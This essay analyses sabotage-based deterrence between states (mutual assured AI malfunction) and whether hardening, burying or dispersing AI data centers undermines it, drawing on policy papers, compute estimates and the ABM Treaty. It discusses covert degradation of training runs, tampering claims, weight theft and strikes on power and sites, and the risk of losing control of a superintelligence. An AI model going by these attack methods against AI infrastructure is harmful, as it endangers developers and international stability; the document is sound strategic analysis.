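# How Rivals May Read the Disclosure of Hardened or Dispersed AI Capacity Under Sabotage-Based Deterrence

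## What is deterrence by sabotage, and what would put AI capacity beyond its reach?

Under sabotage-based deterrence, states restrain each other's AI programs by being able and ready to disrupt them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the best-known version, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in reply.

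MAIM works only while the projects remain open to attack. A state can reduce that exposure by hardening sites or systems so that an attack does less damage, or by dispersing computing capacity over many sites so that losing some does not stop the program. A program is unstrikable for a given rival and kind of attack when that rival could not expect to stop it with such an attack. If the state discloses its protection through an announcement, display or inspection, a rival may conclude that attack is futile, that time to attack is running out, or that it should attack sooner and more widely.

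### Why rivals might sabotage an AI project

Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have reason to fear a rival building it first, whether or not the rival can control it. A state that had sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than others could counter them, and some of those weapons might defeat other states' nuclear deterrents, for instance by revealing where missile submarines hide. If the state lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger, including its allies.

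Both fears center on what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They imagine an AI researcher working at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. If all the copies together sped research up only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) treat the recursion as the activity most worth deterring. They add that, in most projections, it would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

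Some analysts doubt that superintelligence would let one country dominate the others. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that perhaps no country will ever gain a large lead, and that nuclear forces might survive whatever a superintelligence could devise. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment would offer anyone hegemony. Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter as much as reality. A government that believes in a sudden leap may act on that belief.

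Whether the threat of sabotage deters a state from racing depends on what the state expects to gain from winning (G), the cost of the project (C), and the chance that rivals disable it first (p). Racing is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × G exceeds C. The larger the gain relative to the cost, the closer p must be to 1 to deter the state. If the gain is worth ten times the cost, rivals need a 90 percent chance of stopping the project, and if it is worth a hundred times the cost, they need a 99 percent chance. This is a problem for MAIM because the enormous prize that motivates rivals to sabotage a project also makes sabotage less reliable as a deterrent.

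David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes much the same point without the algebra in *Refining MAIM* (2025). He uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that outweighs the gains even if the act succeeds. MAIM is mainly a threat of denial, but Abecassis argues that sabotage would only delay a project. Delay alone seems too weak a threat to move a state that thinks its survival is at stake, so the saboteur would probably have to add punishment, at a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. A state that hardens its data centers is also attempting deterrence by denial, since it is trying to make sabotage likely to fail. Wildeford and Delaney list hardening as an alternative policy for the United States.

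A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a preemptive attack responds to a strike that the attacker believes is imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM preemption and compare it with US efforts against Iran's nuclear program. Both look preventive by these definitions, since no strike is imminent, although Hendrycks and Khoja would count a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat in itself. The difference matters because a preventive attacker chooses when to strike, and news about the target's future protection can change that choice.

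MAIM also lacks a secure second strike, the nuclear forces able to survive an attack and retaliate that stabilized MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need one, because sabotage happens before the danger matures and works even if the victim cannot tell who was responsible. That answers the objection about retaliation, but not Wildeford and Delaney's objection that AI capability grows in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable.

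### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most violent. The lowest step is espionage, in which intelligence agencies read a developer's internal communications and learn what its people and facilities are doing, partly to know what to target later.

The next rung is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly degrade a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, so that the finished model performs worse than expected and nobody is certain why. The paper cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as a precedent. Training runs go wrong unpredictably even without interference, which makes sabotage hard to detect. Above this rung are overt cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, which the victim can recognize as attacks.

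Kinetic attacks are physical strikes on the same targets, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would probably be unnecessary. They place broader hostilities at the top, where deterrence shifts from denial to punishment. These are attacks on many data centers at once, or threats against assets unrelated to AI.

A rival that escalates slowly gives the target time to back down. MIRI's Abecassis adds that gradual escalation also suits an attacker who cannot tell how well mild measures will work without trying them. This uncertainty is probably normal, and protecting AI capacity adds to it.

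### What hardening and dispersal protect

An attacker needs to reach only one essential part of the program. The table lists five such parts. The least familiar is the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the file containing them has the model.

| Part of the program | What hardening does | What dispersal does | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Burial and active defense blunt missiles and drones | A lost site costs only a share of capacity | The construction phase; entrances and surface equipment |
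| Power and cooling | Guarded generators on site reduce reliance on the grid | Separate grids do not fail together | Fuel, transmission lines, waste heat |
| Chips and their supply | Protects chips already installed | Spreads installed chips | Chip factories and trade routes, often abroad |
| Model weights | Computer security and strict access make theft and tampering harder | Spare copies survive an attack | More copies mean more places to steal from |
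| Staff | Vetting and guarded workplaces | Expertise survives the loss of one team | Recruitment, coercion and carelessness |

Burying a data center may protect it from conventional missiles, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that insiders and hackers can still get in, that saboteurs can strike during the long construction, and that rivals can threaten other assets before the site opens. These threats sit both below and above a kinetic strike on the escalation ladder. Spreading a program over thirty ordinary buildings limits the harm a single missile can do, but every site that helps to train the model needs staff, access to the weights and links to other sites, all of which spies can exploit. A heavily guarded building above ground with no outside network connection is hard to hack but remains vulnerable to missiles.

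Theft deserves more attention than its low place on the ladder suggests. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A defender of MAIM, commenting beneath their essay, says such theft is arguably an attack on the project, because it narrows the gap between the two states. So even a program that nobody could destroy might fail to deliver dominance. But theft does not reduce the risk of loss of control, and may increase it by putting a dangerous model into more hands.

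Hardening data centers does not secure the supply of new chips. Hendrycks and Khoja judge the supply chains for the best AI hardware so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. China already faces a milder form of this restriction. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they name export controls as a main constraint. However, a blockade limits a program's growth without disabling the chips it already has.

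Whether a program is "unstrikable" therefore depends on the attacker, the method of attack, and the length of the delay it causes. For example, a program beyond Russia's reach may still be within America's, one protected against missiles may still be vulnerable to bribery, and one that can absorb the loss of a month may not be able to absorb the loss of a year.

### How strikable are programs today?

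Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is now plainly vulnerable to sabotage. Frontier work requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax. Fixing all this soon would take effort that a competitor would rather spend on better models.

The obvious remedy is burial, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect to take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and to push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. They give no detailed costing, so these figures are best read as orders of magnitude. According to *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so burial could stretch a project to between six and ten years. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at one site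 has doubled every seven months. If that trend lasted, a buried site delayed by four years would have about a hundredth of the computing capacity of the newest site above ground. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceX's giant site in Tennessee, will cost about $58 billion when complete, a fraction of the burial estimate.

The targets are conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Colossus 2, which led in September, has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has about 824. About 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the first two is uncertain.

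Colossus 2 is still the largest site by computing capacity, and China's sites are far smaller. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick), with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central figure is about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, although Horinger is probably among the largest AI sites in China. The estimate matters for concealment because it relied on commercial satellite images, and a military intelligence service can presumably do better. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the roofs and looked for water vapor and turning fans as signs of operation. Three zones of the campus contain nearly identical buildings, and the cooling equipment revealed which zone was unlikely to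 house powerful AI chips.

A program that is easy to find and damage can still be hard to stop. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined state to rebuild destroyed data centers or move training elsewhere. Abecassis examines each method on the ladder. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware that varies between sites and is run by several operators would be harder to attack all at once. Conventional weapons would also have trouble reaching enough of the targets.

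Tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, provide a little evidence. In two of them, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. MIRI's Abecassis had yet to encounter a scenario in which unrestricted espionage, cyberwarfare or even kinetic strikes could halt AI development, but called the sample limited. The evidence is also weak because people decide how much damage an attack does in these exercises, so the results reflect their expectations of sabotage rather than any test of the hardware.

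The two camps are partly talking about different kinds of success. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM could be useful even against a state that races regardless, since that state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Delay may well be enough for a rival that fears domination, if it uses the time to catch up. The stalemate in the exercises, which slowed both sides, is close to what such a rival wants. But for a rival that fears loss of control, delay only postpones the danger.

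They also have different target lists in mind. In September 2026, Epoch AI's explorer covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Setting back one leading company might require hitting a handful of them, far fewer than Mazarr's hundreds. An attacker would have to hit many more to leave a whole country unable to train a strong model. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 data-center facilities in China alone, though far from all of them were built for AI.

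### What the surviving sites could do

The length of the list depends on how much a program can achieve with whatever survives an attack. Until recently it could achieve little, because training the most advanced models required computing power concentrated at a single site (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026, *Pooling Europe's compute*), but that requirement is loosening.

The usual way to train one model across several sites is data parallelism, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data. The sites then exchange updates so that all the copies match again, and the cycle repeats. The exchange is the hard part over long distances because it requires fast connections. Google has already trained its Gemini model across multiple sites, according to a company account that Lockwood cites in *multicluster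 training*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* finds that a far larger run, using 10 gigawatts across 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network, is technically feasible.

Newer methods need less communication between data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind design for training across distant data centers with lower bandwidth and more tolerance of hardware failure. Google built it to handle ordinary breakdowns, but a run that can continue after losing part of its hardware can also, within limits, survive the bombing of that hardware. *Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute Across An Entire Data Center* (Miller, 2026) reports that the approach could supplement giant clusters but not replace them, because the tightest training loops for the largest models still require enormous purpose-built facilities. Epoch AI's *how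 far can decentralized training over the internet scale* notes that governments can easily track computing power spread across many large data centers joined by dedicated fiber, much as they can in a few massive ones. An attacker could also cut the fiber between sites.

Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 may matter more than any of this. Kaplan (2026) revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs do not grow much.

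An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and large training runs commonly achieve around 40 percent of that. By a rough calculation, Colossus 2 could then complete 10²⁶ operations in under three days, and Horinger in about five weeks. A developer willing to wait a hundred days would need some 29,000 H100-equivalents, drawing perhaps 25 megawatts at the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Colossus 2. Epoch's ranking generally leaves out sites planned for less than about 100 megawatts, and smaller sites are harder to find. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. It looks just as bad for a strategy of bombing them. It also weakens the burial estimate, which assumes that a state has to bury one of the world's largest supercomputers, because a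 25-megawatt site would require far less excavation.

Large sites still matter. In a reply to backslashN, another user, Vladimir Nesov, noted that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10²⁶ operations. The final training run is also only part of the work. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, notes that bigger data centers let laboratories run more and larger experiments, which lead to better algorithms. An intelligence recursion would need enough computing power to run thousands of AI researchers at once. McCandlish also considers computing power an important foundation of AI research. Destroying the biggest sites would therefore probably slow a leading program considerably, and a recursion most of all. But the staff would keep what they had learned, copies of the weights stored elsewhere would survive,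 and a smaller site could use both to continue the work.

If Mazarr, Abecassis, and Wildeford and Delaney are right, much AI capacity is already beyond the reach of sabotage, and disclosing this would change a rival's beliefs but not its options. A government that had already dismissed sabotage would learn little, while one that relied on it for security would learn that its plan had never been sound. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, protection on that scale would change what rivals can do. It would take years to build, and much of the work would be visible by satellite before anyone announced it.

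## Does hardening AI capacity break the terms of sabotage-based deterrence?

If protection puts an AI program out of its rivals' reach, those rivals become less safe. They may also feel cheated if they had held back on the understanding that both sides would stay exposed to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this view in their 2025 paper on MAIM. They warn that even rumors of fortification could cause fear, and they propose formal understandings against it.

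The argument that hardening breaks the terms of deterrence starts from the premise that a state refrains from bidding for superintelligence because its rivals could disable the attempt. On this view, a state that deeply protects its project removes that ability and so leaves the arrangement, gaining at its rivals' expense for as long as they keep to it. Game theorists call this defection, and a common response is to stop cooperating with the defector. But the argument infers an obligation to remain vulnerable from rivals' ability to sabotage, so it needs to explain where that obligation comes from.

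### Does restraint depend on exposure?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney breaks MAIM into three claims, treating the United States as the leader for simplicity. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. The second is that China therefore sabotages American projects badly enough to delay them by at least six months. The third is that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 percent and each of the others about 60 percent, assuming the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these gives MAIM roughly a 25 percent chance of working as described.

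The review gives hardening as a reason the United States might not back down, but vulnerability would not be the only reason for American restraint. Delaney expects the American public to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and thinks China might slow its own program in return for an American slowdown. A government worried about safety itself could also present a concession to China as caution. If these motives were strong enough, a state could harden its data centers and still not race.

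Barnett and Scher (2025) state the underlying condition more exactly in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda. Rivals must be able to detect and respond to a dangerous project within its breakout time, the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. If detection takes D months, disruption S months and breakout B months, the threat works only while D + S is less than B.

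Suppose breakout takes twelve months, and rivals need three months to notice and two to sabotage the project. If hardening stretches the sabotage campaign from two months to six, the threat survives, because rivals still finish in nine months. If hardening stretches it to ten, the threat fails, because rivals would need thirteen. So partial protection need not break the arrangement, and whether a given bunker does may depend on how fast breakout is. A state can also defeat the threat without hardening, either by hiding its project, which raises the detection time D, or by finding better algorithms, which lowers the breakout time B.

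All three quantities can also move in the other direction. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could let each other monitor their AI activities, or lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers and chip factories, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required its parties to scrap warships. In principle, a state that hardened its sites could offer such measures as compensation, but rivals would find it hard to agree on how much monitoring makes up for a given amount of protection.

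### How much power does protection remove?

Missile silos provide a historical test of whether hardening takes away an attacker's power. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used Soviet archives to reconstruct how well the Soviet Union had protected its land-based nuclear missiles. The silos at the core of the force in the late 1960s could withstand a blast pressure of at most 30 pounds per square inch. By 1979 the Soviet Union had refurbished more than 800 of its 1,400 silos. About 330 of those could withstand 1,500 pounds per square inch, and the rest 450 or 900.

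The gain did not last. Podvig finds that the number of Soviet missiles likely to survive an American first strike fell steadily after 1979, as the United States introduced more accurate missiles with larger warheads. The Soviet Union recognized the limits of hardening and put great effort into missiles that could move by road or rail. A state trying to stop a hardened AI project might likewise regain the ability to do so by improving its means of attack, but it may not have ten years to make those improvements.

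An attacker can also bypass the protection. Delaney suggests that China might plant malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be unable to trust its own models for military uses, the ones most likely to bring dominance. Delaney also raises the possibility of a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage power grids and data centers and set AI development back by years. Burying a data center would not counter a claim of tampering or protect the grid that supplies it from the pulse. But only a desperate attacker would use a nuclear weapon, so this option does little to preserve an everyday threat of sabotage.

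Repeated sabotage can also erode the threat of further sabotage. Barnett and Scher ask whether the number of usable methods might fall to zero as each side strengthens its defenses and uses up the methods it has. An attack often shows the victim which weakness to fix, so a state that only repaired the damage and closed the gaps could, after enough attacks, become impossible to sabotage. Those repairs would end the arrangement as surely as a deliberate program of fortification, though it would be odd to call them a defection.

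### What is there to defect from?

No treaty obliges states to leave their AI projects open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, so states in such an arrangement have promised nothing, although more stable forms would include verification and enforcement. They report an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that the threat to sabotage AI development is "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defense. Even if they are right, a state's right to defend itself does not oblige its rival to remain easy to attack.

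A state can breach an expectation without breaking a promise. If a rival simply predicted that the state would stay exposed and planned accordingly, hardening is unwelcome but not a betrayal. The rival has a stronger complaint if the state knew that the rival was relying on this exposure and had accepted the same exposure in return. For example, two governments might each hold off from burying data centers and tell the other that they had noticed its restraint. They would then have a tacit bargain, which either could break by burying its data centers.

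Unwritten limits sometimes restrain states. Delaney points out that nobody has specified exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down a Russian jet, yet Russia is probably more careful than if incursions always went unpunished. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point about the American power grid, which no rival has taken down although the United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation. Both examples concern acts against another country, whereas a state that buries a data center is building on its own land, and governments have long protected valuable things at home without anyone treating it as an offense.

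Barnett and Scher want a red line to be something that rivals can monitor, that states have clearly communicated, and that relates to the act they want to prevent. Burying a very large data center meets the first requirement, because satellites can see the excavation. It does not meet the second until a government announces that it would object. It meets the third only loosely, because the fear is of superintelligence and the buried computers might have nothing to do with it. Better computer security is even harder to police, because outsiders may not see it at all. Barnett and Scher suggest one possible rule, an international ban on putting data centers in bunkers or on submarines. This would make some kinds of hardening clear violations but would still allow many other protections.

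Without a rule, rivals have to judge hardening by its context. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a state that pursues superintelligence at all costs while other states respond with escalating interventions and demands for transparency and negotiations. If the state ignores all this and hardens its project, they write, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and can justifiably consider "sober next steps." Much of that confirmation comes from the refusal to negotiate. A state that hardened its sites before anyone had complained and then agreed to talks would not fit the description.

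Even in the case Hendrycks and Khoja describe, the escalating interventions would include sabotage, and a state whose training runs keep failing because of foreign interference has an obvious reason to protect them, whatever its aims. Elsewhere in the essay, they advise states only to avoid hardening "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation." That seems to leave room for milder protection, but they do not say how much.

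### Does it matter if both sides harden?

A state defects only if others keep observing the restraint it has abandoned. If two rivals harden at about the same pace, neither exploits the other, and the arrangement lapses. The laggard may still lose more, since sabotage may be its only way to hold the leader back, whereas the leader gives up only the ability to sabotage a program that was already behind. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. China might also stay behind even with the same models as the United States, because it lacks computing power. Mutual hardening could therefore make an existing lead permanent. But hardening takes time and money, and Delaney thinks the delay could let China catch up.

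Uncertainty may lead both sides to harden even if both would rather stay exposed. Delaney argues that, without confidence that rivals are complying, each side faces pressure to defect first. Suppose, for example, that a state values mutual exposure at 3, hardening alone at 2, mutual hardening at 1, and being exposed alone at 0. If q is the probability that its rival stays exposed, then staying exposed is worth 3q on average and hardening is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. The state should stay exposed if q is above one half. If being exposed alone would be a disaster, worth −8 instead of 0, the state needs to be more than 90 percent sure that its rival will stay exposed.

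Verification can help in either version, because it raises each side's confidence in the other. It helps much less if a state would rather be the only one hardened than have both sides stay exposed, for example because it hopes to reach superintelligence first and dominate. If the value of hardening alone rises from 2 to 4, the state does better by hardening whatever its rival does. Inspectors could still report the hardening, but other states would also need to be able to punish it or undo the gain. While construction is under way, a state hardening for advantage looks the same from outside as one hardening because it doesn't trust its rival.

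### What the ABM Treaty limited

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is a precedent for an agreement to stay vulnerable. It limited missile defenses, which left each superpower open to the other's retaliation. Barnett and Scher cite the treaty as an example of the effort that went into keeping nuclear deterrence stable, since missile defenses might have undermined it. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might no longer fear retaliation, and its rival might build more missiles to get through.

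The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) prohibited a defense of the whole national territory. It allowed each country two defended areas with a radius of 150 kilometers, one centered on the capital and the other containing silos for intercontinental missiles. Each area could hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles. The treaty also restricted the radars that guide interceptors and banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. A protocol signed in July 1974 cut the allowance to one area per country. The Soviet Union could defend Moscow and the United States could defend a missile field, although each could switch to the other kind of area once.

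None of these limits restricted how strong a silo could be. The treaty defined an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory," which covers interceptors but not reinforced silos. The Interim Agreement, signed the same day to limit offensive missiles, barred the two countries from starting new silos but let them modernize old ones. According to the State Department (1972), the parties understood that modernization could increase a silo's dimensions by no more than 10 to 15 percent. The Soviet Union carried out much of the hardening that Podvig describes while these agreements were in force. The State Department also noted that the treaty did not restrict air defenses, so long as neither side tested or converted them for use against ballistic missiles.

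The treaty is therefore an awkward model for a ban on hardened data centers. It left both superpowers free to bury valuable equipment and defend it against aircraft, which are two of the main ways to protect a data center from physical attack. It even allowed the United States to defend missile silos with interceptors. The negotiators could leave cities exposed while letting each side protect its retaliatory weapons, because cities and weapons were mostly in different places. Under MAIM, a data center is both the source of the danger and what must stay exposed, so either side of a debate over hardening could cite the treaty, depending on whether it compares data centers to cities or to silos.

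The treaty is more useful as an example of how to define defection as a specific act. It counted components under construction as well as finished ones, and the State Department explained that the United States would have to abandon an ABM complex it had begun in Montana. Each side agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of checking compliance, and not to impede them by deliberate concealment. A joint commission handled ambiguous cases. A rule on burying data centers could use all of these provisions, because the start of construction is visible and the sites can be counted. Such a rule would be much harder to write for passwords, encryption or staff vetting.

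The treaty also let either party withdraw openly, on six months' notice, if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests and explained what those events were. The United States withdrew in June 2002, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. A country that withdraws openly, unlike one that cheats, tells the other side that it no longer has to hold back. A state that announces plans to harden its AI capacity gives its rivals something like notice. If it announces the work only after finishing it, they have lost the chance to react while their threat of sabotage still worked.

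The hardened Soviet silos were legal but still caused alarm. Podvig reports that American estimates put their strength at 5,000 pounds per square inch, and even as high as 15,000 to 25,000, when the best of them reached 1,500. American analysts judged the nuclear balance using estimates of how many Soviet missiles would survive a first strike, and many believed that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Podvig finds that the program's main purpose was to be able to retaliate. So even a clear rule that permits some protection may not reassure a rival that overestimates how well the protection works.

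### The band of tolerable security

Rivals could hardly demand that AI projects have no protection, since anyone might then steal a dangerous model. Barnett and Scher argue that sabotage-based deterrence requires security at the leading projects to stay within a narrow range. It must be strong enough to keep models from non-state actors such as terrorists, but weak enough for states to see each other's progress and sabotage each other. Hendrycks similarly prefers security that can stop terrorists to security that can stop superpowers.

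Projects need enough hardening to keep out the strongest criminal or terrorist group, but not so much that the weakest state whose threat must stay credible can no longer sabotage them. If Russia must be able to sabotage American projects, they can be hardened less than if only China mattered. If a criminal group becomes as capable as that weakest state, no level of hardening meets both conditions.

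The width of the band depends on the kind of attack. Guards, fences and careful vetting stop most terrorists from reaching a data center, and few terrorists have missiles that can destroy one from a distance. A state could therefore leave its data centers above ground without making terrorist attacks much easier. Computer security is less selective, because a flaw that a foreign intelligence service could exploit is also open to any criminal who finds it. If AI tools give small groups the skills that only intelligence services used to have, developers will need stronger defenses to keep those groups out, and those defenses will also keep out some states.

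Barnett and Scher ask whether states could expose their projects to sabotage only "by the right actors", and look for a "palatable and viable version" of putting bombs under each other's data centers. One could imagine a treaty that lets a rival trigger a power cutoff inside an otherwise well-defended site. A state could then harden against everyone else without defecting, because its rival could still stop the project. But the state would have to trust its rival not to use the cutoff in an unrelated dispute, and hackers would have a strong reason to look for it.

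### Why advice on hardening reverses

An adviser who wants MAIM to work would consider security above the band a mistake. Delaney lists policies the United States might adopt if one prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. One is not to pursue security level 5, a standard meant to withstand the most capable states. China could then see more of what American projects were doing, and its cyberattacks would be more effective, so it would have less need of missiles. Another is to put data centers in remote places, away from critical military and civilian sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate.

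The list for someone who prefers an American race contains the opposite advice. The United States should harden its data centers in advance, invest in distributed training, and commit itself to severe retaliation for any sabotage. Delaney does not choose between the lists. The choice depends on how bad one thinks a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without a long delay, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone who expects an unrestrained race to end in a loss of control may accept the danger of sabotage to slow the race. People who fear nuclear escalation most may want to avoid threats of sabotage altogether.

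Delaney puts the probability that MAIM will work at about 25 percent. If that is right, a country that leaves itself exposed to preserve the arrangement will probably find that there was none to preserve. Some countries might still accept those odds to avoid a catastrophe, and hardening could lower the odds further. But the low odds make it harder to argue that a country that hardens is defecting. Its government can say it is protecting itself because it never believed its rivals would be restrained.

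Delaney advises the United States, if it races, to pair hardening with commitments that would convince China that America does not plan to crush it. Such commitments might ease some of the fear that hardening causes. Delaney doubts they could do much, though, because it is hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would still bind it once it became dominant.

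## Why might a rival find the disclosure stabilizing?

A rival has little reason to attack an AI program if it knows the attack would fail. Once the program's owner no longer fears a strike, it has less reason to rush its work or keep its forces on alert. This is the denial reading of a disclosure, named for deterrence by denial. On this reading, vulnerability to attack makes a crisis dangerous, so a state that openly protects its program makes both sides safer, even though it abandons the mutual vulnerability on which MAIM depends.

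Protection can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. A rival that wrongly believes it can destroy a bunker may attack, and the bunker will then limit the damage but won't have prevented the conflict. Karl Mueller makes a more general argument, that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than the actual rate of progress. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. Artificial general intelligence means, roughly, AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people. In another chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that the worst danger lies in a long period when states cannot tell what their rivals are capable of, and that a more transparent race might be more stable. Kreps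 is writing about AI capabilities, but uncertainty about how well a site would withstand attack could lead to the same kind of miscalculation.

### Why exposure may be the greater danger

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." They argue that it is hard to tell when a rival's program has become dangerous. Suppose a company bars most of its staff from a building and electricity use there doubles. The company may have started an intelligence recursion, or it may be testing a new cooling system. Under MAIM, a government that waits for a better explanation may lose its chance to act, so each side would watch the other almost obsessively and might attack on a false alarm. If neither side could disable the other's program, the same news would be less urgent, and each would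 have time to find out what it meant.

Mazarr later added that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, because it requires both sides to be ready to launch a first strike, which mutual assured destruction had made pointless. He admits that both superpowers toyed with first-strike weapons and plans for fighting a nuclear war, but thinks their senior leaders always recognized that large nuclear strikes were futile.

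Vulnerability to sabotage can also encourage a developer to rush. Mazarr and the other two critics point out that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. A developer that expects sabotage in six months therefore has a reason to finish in five, perhaps by skipping safety tests. Protecting the project removes that reason, although the developer may still rush to beat its competitors.

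Hendrycks and Khoja would probably object that nobody can choose whether to have this standoff. They say that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' AI projects and that cyber commands routinely prepare to disrupt them. If so, giving up MAIM as a doctrine would leave much of the threat in place. That also strengthens the case for protection, since a state cannot count on its rivals to give up capabilities they would have built anyway.

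### Proposals that rely on protection

Mueller calls the denial approach "protect and preempt." It includes hardening, dispersal, concealment, decoys and spare capacity on allies' territory, all in place before a crisis. A rival can take a finished bunker into account without guessing at anyone's resolve, whereas a threat to retaliate works only if the rival believes that some future government will carry it out.

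Mueller adds that most protective measures give a state little new power to attack, unlike the missiles and aircraft it might otherwise buy to deter a strike. A rival can still object to the work done inside a bunker, but it has no reason to fear the bunker itself as a weapon.

Protection and retaliation can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Mueller thinks the American and Chinese militaries, including their nuclear arsenals, already do much to deter a large attack on either country's infrastructure. They do less to deter hacking or quiet sabotage, because an attacker may hope to go untraced. If protection defeats these small attacks, only large ones remain, and the rival could not hide those.

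The "preempt" half of the approach fits the denial reading badly. Preempting means attacking the rival's offensive forces before they can do harm, which Mueller acknowledges could start a major war. If a government disclosed a bunker while also disabling the missiles and hacking units that threatened it, the disclosure would be unlikely to reassure the rival.

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, puts protection at the center of a broader policy. The United States would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society for AI-enabled attacks through better computer security, public training and plans for running essential services when systems fail. It would also formally promise not to attack China's AI program, and seek the same promise in return. In effect, the United States would be telling China that it cannot stop the American program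 and that the United States will not try to stop China's.

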